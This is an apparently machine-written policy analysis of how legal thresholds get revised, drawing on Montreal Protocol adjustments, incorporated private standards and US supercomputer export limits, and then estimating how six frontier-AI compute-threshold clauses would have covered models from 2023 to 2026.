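The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. But under Article 2(9), the parties can tighten or otherwise adjust controls on chemicals already listed by a decision at one of their meetings. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries present and of the others. The decision binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the UN sends notice of it, according to the text in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

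The UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists 14 sets of adjustments, which the parties agreed at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. In 2007 they also sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs.

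Some of the changes were as small as a change to a compute threshold would be. The Montreal Protocol parties' 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered a percentage in the formula that caps each developed country's use of HCFCs from 3.1 to 2.8. The parties can also use the procedure to loosen controls, as they did in 2018 when they allowed a few narrow uses of HCFCs to continue.

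Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect much sooner than amendments come to bind every party. The parties agreed on the first adjustments in London on June 29, 1990, and these entered into force on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment from the same meeting entered into force in 1992, but only for countries that had ratified it. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, it took until 2014 for every party to ratify the treaty's first four amendments, 15 years after the parties adopted the fourth.

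Regular evidence made it easier to agree on adjustments. The treaty requires the parties to assess its controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Expert panels have published reports since 1989. Adjustments must be based on these assessments, so the parties start with a shared account of the damage and of what industry can do about it. The EU can change a compute threshold about as quickly through delegated acts, but those acts are not based on regular assessments.

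The procedure's main weakness is that it applies only to listed chemicals. Many companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The parties couldn't control HFCs through an adjustment. They discussed the problem for six years before agreeing in 2015 to work toward an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali in October 2016 and which entered into force in January 2019. A regulator that could change only the compute threshold would have the same problem if developers shifted to methods that use little training compute.

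### Adopting somebody else's standard

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up its phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals if the Montreal Protocol's schedule becomes faster. Congress has similarly tied American law to later decisions by private standards bodies. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a statute can adopt future versions of an outside standard, whereas a federal regulation can adopt only a specified version.

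One of their examples is the coverage definition in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which defines "drug" to include anything recognized in the *United States Pharmacopeia*, a reference work that a private nonprofit organization revises. Read literally, the definition would let the organization bring a product under drug law by adding it to the book, but courts have resisted that reading. In 1977 a federal appeals court rejected the Food and Drug Administration's argument that being listed in the *Pharmacopeia* made high-dose vitamins A and D drugs.

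In 2008 Congress made the toy safety standard of ASTM International, a private standards organization, legally binding and gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission a veto over revisions. ASTM notifies the Commission when it revises the standard, and the revision becomes law 180 days later unless the Commission decides within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. A delay at the Commission therefore doesn't hold up the change. The 2023 version became mandatory in April 2024.

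The main objection is that private bodies shouldn't make law, especially for their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let large coal producers, together with miners, set working hours for the whole industry. When the Court upheld the telephone subsidy program in 2025, it also rejected a complaint about the private company that helps run the program, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions. The toy rule seems less open to this objection than the drug definition. But ASTM sells its standards, so a small company may have to pay to read the law it must obey.

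The competition problem would be serious in AI. If a law adopted the Frontier Model Forum's future definitions, the AI companies that fund the Forum could influence whether their rivals have legal duties. A standards body with more varied members would be better, with the government able to veto its revisions, as in the toy rule. The veto should apply to revisions that make the law too narrow as well as those that make it too broad.

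### Petitions and expiry dates

A statute can also let outsiders start a revision. In 2020 Congress allowed anyone to petition the EPA to restrict HFCs in particular products. The EPA has 180 days to grant or deny a petition and must finish a rule within two years of granting one. It granted a group of petitions in October 2021 and issued the resulting rule in October 2023. The EPA has no such deadline for setting the emission limits that should follow a successful petition to add a hazardous air pollutant.

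Petitions can also overwhelm an agency. By 1984 the EPA had a backlog of hundreds of petitions from companies that wanted it to stop classifying their wastes as hazardous. It had granted some of them temporary exemptions without public comment. Congress ordered those exemptions to end after two years unless the EPA completed a proper review. Most petitions about an AI threshold would probably come from developers seeking exclusion. If a regulator may answer late, it should at least keep those developers covered while it decides, and give priority to petitions from researchers who have found a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover.

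A sunset clause, which ends a provision on a set date unless someone renews it, is safer on an exemption from a duty than on the duty itself. The 1984 rule on temporary exemptions was a sunset clause, and it worked because the companies that wanted an exemption needed the EPA to act. Sunset clauses for whole laws have a worse record. The Export Administration Act, which authorized controls on computers and other goods, expired in August 1994, and Congress did not agree on a lasting replacement until 2018. Presidents used emergency powers to keep the rules in force for most of that time. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) revised computer controls more than three years after the act had expired. If a state's frontier AI law expired during a similar deadlock, the governor might have no emergency powers to replace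 it.

### Export limits on supercomputers

The same computer controls provide the longest record of a government revising a threshold for computing power. Supercomputers can help a country design nuclear weapons, so the United States requires licenses to export the fastest ones to some buyers. It used to rate them in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the limit as 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. For the tier that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, it required a license above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones.

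Congress slowed later increases through section 1211 of a 1997 defense act. Exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in that tier. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. The president could raise this notification level only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days, reduced to 60 days from October 2000. The report had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security.

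The president could raise the license limit for civilian buyers without that wait, so the two numbers moved apart.

| Change announced | License limit for civilian buyers | New notification level | Notification level in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS | Early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 26, 2001 |
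| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 20, 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) shows the effect of the longer wait. From the fall of 2000, a company could sell a 20,000-MTOPS computer to a buyer in China without a license, but until late February 2001 it had to notify the government and wait for objections. The notification level then rose to 28,000 MTOPS, and 22 days later it rose to 85,000.

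The limit still rose much faster than environmental standards change. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase, or roughly a doubling every year from 1992. Computer makers lobbied for each increase, so the speed is weak evidence that a government would lower an AI threshold as readily.

GAO also found that the latest revision rested on poor evidence. The president's report repeated an industry prediction that ten named companies would soon make servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would reach about 190,000 MTOPS. By May 2002 only one of the ten was making such servers. The report also contained little analysis of what a foreign military could do with them. In effect, the government let the limit follow the market and hardly examined whether the danger had changed, although the statute required it to consider both.

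Buyers could get around the limit by linking ordinary computers together. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the license limit was 28,000. Raising the limit couldn't solve that problem, because each machine in a cluster could be far below any sensible limit. Distillation creates a similar problem for a compute threshold.

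The government was slow to replace the measure itself. By the end of 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments had concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and a Washington think tank all recommended abandoning it. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favored ending the computer controls but kept them because the 1997 statute required them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the statute's computer provisions.

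The replacement came from an international forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 40 countries coordinated their export controls. Its members agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The president reported to Congress on February 3, 2006, and the new rule took effect on April 24. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS had treated machines built from cheap, common processors as equivalent to specialized supercomputers with greater military value. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision calculations and gives different weights to different designs:

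adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of high-precision operations per second.

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, so a computer with vector processors needed a license above about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second, and one without them needed a license above 2.5 trillion. The formula applied to whole computers, so it still didn't prevent buyers from combining computers into clusters. The government had partly accepted such clusters, since it chose the limit with Chinese ones in mind.

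Officials had also forgotten to update some of their limits. One provision on processing license applications still referred to 500 MTOPS in 2006, because the Bureau had "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the main limit. A separate antiterrorism control began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. Legislators who use a compute threshold in several laws could avoid this by defining it in one law and referring to that definition in the others.

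The new limit soon needed raising too. The Wassenaar countries agreed on one increase in December 2015, but the president did not report it to Congress until June 1, 2016, and the American rule followed on September 20, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). Section 1211, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, still states its threshold in MTOPS. In June 2017, eleven years after the government stopped using that measure, President Trump delegated the duty to report changes under the section to the Secretary of Commerce.

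## How each mechanism would have performed from 2023 to 2026

The calculation below estimates which models a frontier AI law would have covered at the end of each year from 2023 to 2026 under six ways of updating it. It assumes the law took effect in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold. The calculation is an original illustration based on public estimates, not a finding from the literature, and some of its inputs are weak.

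### The record of models

Capability scores come from the Epoch AI Capabilities Index as it stood on September 1, 2026. The index includes about 190 models released between October 2023 and August 13, 2026. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. The index could therefore miss a dangerous biology model.

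Compute estimates come mainly from Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, plus the estimate for Grok 4. Most later closed models have no usable estimate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the most capable systems are the least transparent.

The 2026 counts for compute thresholds are therefore projections. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. For 10^25 FLOP, assuming steady growth from the 33 models known in mid-2025 to Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 gives 55 to 85 models. Extending the same pattern to lower thresholds gives 80 to 120 models at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

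The calculation also needs a danger line. No public test provides one, so the calculation uses the score that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would probably have had in 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 models gained 13.6 points from a 53-fold increase in compute, or about 7.9 points per tenfold increase. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 126. At the Llama rate, increasing its compute to 10^26 FLOP would have added 5.4 points, which puts the danger line at about 132. Using only the two largest Llama models gives a flatter slope and a line near 129. Either score marks a fixed level of general capability and doesn't prove that a model can cause a catastrophe.

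By this measure, no model was above the danger line at the end of 2023. Seven models from four developers were above it at the end of 2024, 63 from ten developers at the end of 2025, and 121 from 13 developers by August 13, 2026.

### Six clauses

All the compute clauses start at 10^26 FLOP.

- **Fixed line.** The threshold never changes.
- **Eight-year review.** The agency finishes its review more than four years late, as the EPA does on average.
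- **Annual advice.** An official first advises the legislature in January 2025. The legislature agrees that year to a tenfold cut, the same change that California's AB 1 proposes, and it takes effect in January 2026.
- **Agency power.** Each December the agency works out how far efficiency has improved. Its new threshold is in force twelve months later.
- **Constant-capability formula.** The threshold falls threefold a year from the end of 2023, in line with the older consensus on efficiency gains.
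- **One-year rule.** The law covers every model that scores higher than the best model of a year earlier.

In the table, "known" marks counts based only on published compute estimates. The last column lists one model that the clause would have wrongly missed or caught, and the aim that the clause would have failed to meet: covering the few leaders, covering models above the danger line, or both.

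| Date | Clause | Threshold | Models | Developers | Notable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | All five compute clauses | 10^26 | 0 | 0 | Missed GPT-4 (leaders) |
| | One-year rule | Score of 119 | 4 | 2 | Missed Claude 2.1 (leaders) |
| End of 2024 | Fixed line, review, advice, agency | 10^26 | 0 known | 0 known | Missed o1 (both) |
| | Formula | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 known | 5 | Missed DeepSeek-V3 (danger) |
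| | One-year rule | Score of 126 | 24 | 9 | Caught Phi-4 (both) |
| End of 2025 | Fixed line, review, advice | 10^26 | 3 known | 2 | Missed GPT-5 (both) |
| | Agency | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11 known | 6 | Caught Llama 3.1-405B (both) |
| | Formula | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 40 | About 11 | Missed DeepSeek-R1 (danger) |
| | One-year rule | Score of 143 | 28 | 8 | Missed DeepSeek-R1 (danger) |
| 2026 | Fixed line, review | 10^26 | About 30 | 5–8 | Caught Grok 3 (leaders) |
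| | Advice | 10^25 | 55–85 | 12 or more | Caught Mistral Large (both) |
| | Agency | 1.1 × 10^25 | 50–80 | 11 or more | Missed DeepSeek-R1 (danger) |
| | Formula | 3.7 × 10^24 | 80–120 | 14 or more | Missed Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (danger) |
| | One-year rule | Score of 150 | 40 | 10 | Missed Inkling (danger) |

(For 2026, the one-year rule's figures are for August 13 and the others are for the end of the year. The developer counts for 2026 under the compute clauses are guesses based on which companies had large runs or enough hardware for them.)

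The two kinds of model count are not directly comparable because the capability index scores updates and small versions of a model separately, while the compute counts usually count them as one. The developer counts are a better basis for comparison.

### Covering the few leaders

The fixed threshold would have performed badly at first because it was too high. No known model crossed it until Grok 3 in February 2025, so the law would have covered none of the leading developers for its first 16 months.

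It then missed some of the best models because developers had shifted effort into post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, yet it became the best model in the index in August 2025.

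By 2026 the fixed threshold covered models that had fallen far behind the best one. Grok 3 used more than four times the threshold but scored 139, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.

The eight-year review gives the same results as the fixed line, because the first review wouldn't be due until October 2031. With the average delay, it would finish in 2036. Even an agency that met every deadline wouldn't have changed the threshold before the end of 2026, so the long interval matters more here than the delay.

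An agency told to keep covering the leading developers would also have had to lower the threshold at first. At the end of 2024, the five developers with the largest known training runs were Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Zhipu, whose largest runs used between 3.6 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. To cover all five, the agency would have set the next year's threshold at about 3.6 × 10^25, almost the same as the 3.3 × 10^25 chosen by an agency told to keep the threshold at a fixed level of danger. The two aims conflicted less than growth rates alone suggest because the initial threshold of 10^26 was well above the largest known runs.

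A year later, in 2026, the two agencies would have disagreed about where to set the threshold. Published estimates would have supported about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for covering the top five developers, and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for covering models above a fixed level of danger. The first figure is probably too low, since it relies on old estimates for Google and Meta.

The one-year rule always covered the best model, and the number of developers it covered stayed between eight and ten from 2024 to 2026. One reason it covered more than a few is that open-weight models are close behind closed ones. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a one-year window includes the best open-weight models.

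A shorter window would have been more selective. On August 13, 2026, a six-month window would have covered 12 models from five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot. It would have left out xAI's Grok 4.6, which scored 156.15 against a threshold of 156.22. That difference of 0.07 points is too small to be meaningful, because the 90 percent range for Grok 4.6's score is almost four points wide.

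The one-year rule had the same problem near its bar of 150. Thinking Machines released two models on the same day in July 2026. The rule would have covered the smaller one, Inkling-Small, which scored 150.17, but not the larger one, Inkling, which scored 148.73. Seven of the 40 models it covered had score ranges that reached below 150, and 12 models it left out had ranges that reached above 150.

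### Holding the danger line

None of the clauses reliably covered models above the danger line. As far as published estimates show, the fixed line covered none of the seven such models at the end of 2024 and three of the 63 a year later.

The formula was designed for this aim and did better, but it still missed whole companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had models scoring above 132 by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's list contains no run above 10^25 FLOP from any of them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 140 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the formula would have covered it only when the threshold fell to 3.7 × 10^24 at the end of 2026, almost two years after its release.

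By then even smaller models had passed the danger line. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scored 145. Its name indicates that it has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. If Alibaba had trained it on 100 trillion tokens, a generous assumption, the usual estimate of its training compute would be 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^14, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the formula's threshold for the end of 2026.

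The agency would have used the same efficiency rate as the formula, but a year later. At the end of 2025, its threshold would have covered 11 known models, compared with about 40 under the formula. Annual advice would have left the threshold unchanged for two years, then lowered it in one step to slightly below the agency's. This assumes that the legislature acted on the first advice it received. If it had ignored the advice, the clause would have performed no better than the fixed threshold.

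While few models were above the danger line, the one-year rule would have covered them well. At the end of 2024 it would have included all seven, along with 17 models below the line. Then the bar rose past the danger line, and older models began to drop out. The rule would have covered DeepSeek-R1 from its release in January 2025 until December 17, when OpenAI's o1 turned one and raised the bar to 143. By August 2026 the rule would have left out 81 of the 121 models above the danger line.

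### If efficiency improves faster or slower

Halving or doubling the yearly efficiency gain makes a large difference to the formula.

| Yearly efficiency gain | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | When it covers DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Not by the end of 2026 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | End of 2026 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | End of 2025 |

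By the end of 2026, the formula's highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of 64. At a gain of 1.5, the formula would mostly cover large companies and would hardly hold the danger line. At a gain of 6, it would cover Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B if Alibaba trained it on more than about 26 trillion tokens, but it would also cover many small developers. The agency's threshold changes in the same way a year later. The fixed line, the late review and the one-year rule don't use an efficiency rate, so their coverage is the same at any gain.

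DeepSeek-V3's training compute suggests that a threefold yearly cut was too slow. The model reached the danger line in December 2024 with at most about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, 1/25 of what the calculation assumes a developer needed a year earlier. This comparison relies on one unusually efficient developer and on GPT-4's score, which has a 90 percent range of 121 to 130. That is too little evidence to put a 25-fold yearly cut in a statute, but enough to doubt that the formula erred toward covering too much.

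### If the compute estimates are wrong

The 90 percent range for the error in Epoch AI's estimates from test scores runs from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 5.0, so an error of a factor of three is quite possible. The list's figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, may be too low. Epoch AI elsewhere puts the model's pre-training cost at around $200 million, which would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the rental prices used earlier for SB 1047.

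If closed models used three times their estimated compute, the fixed line would have covered four models from four developers at the end of 2024, instead of none, and ten known models from five developers at the end of 2025, instead of three from two. If they used a third of the estimate, the line would have covered only Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from xAI.

The formula's count at the end of 2024 is even less certain. It covers five known models on the central estimates, about 12 if closed models used three times as much compute as estimated, and only one if they used a third as much. That one is Llama 3.1-405B, an open model whose compute is well known because Meta published its size and training data. It scored 129, below the danger line, so on the low estimates the formula would appear to cover no known model above the line.

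These errors affect the reconstruction more than they would affect a law that required developers to report their compute. A regulator that relied on outside estimates would face the same errors.

Revisions to the index affect the one-year rule, though compute errors don't. An earlier version of Epoch AI's index put Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2. In the September 2026 version, GPT-5.2 is ahead by a quarter of a point. Epoch AI recalculates all scores together whenever it adds results, so a model's legal status could change without anyone retesting it.

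### Speed or measure

The agency and the formula use the same measure and efficiency rate, so they differ only in how quickly they update the threshold. Because of its one-year delay, the agency's threshold would have been three times as high as the formula's, and at the end of 2024 it would have missed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the formula would have covered.

Letting an agency update the compute threshold, however often, would not have fixed both the DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1-405B errors. Llama scored 11 points lower than R1 but used roughly ten times as much compute, so any threshold low enough to cover R1 would also have covered Llama.

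A threshold fixed at a score of 132 would have covered R1 and excluded Llama without any updates. This result is partly circular, because the same index defines the danger line. Developers would also have learned their scores only after training. Still, the result shows that most of the errors in keeping coverage at the danger line came from using compute as the measure.

Covering the leading developers depended on both how quickly the definition was updated and what it measured. Lowering the threshold to 3.6 × 10^25 by the end of 2024 would have covered five leading developers without changing the compute measure. From 2025, some of the best models no longer came from the largest training runs, so a compute threshold could identify the leading companies only if each of them also had a large run. The one-year rule avoided that problem. Its remaining error came mostly from the width of the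 window, which the legislature would have chosen at the start.
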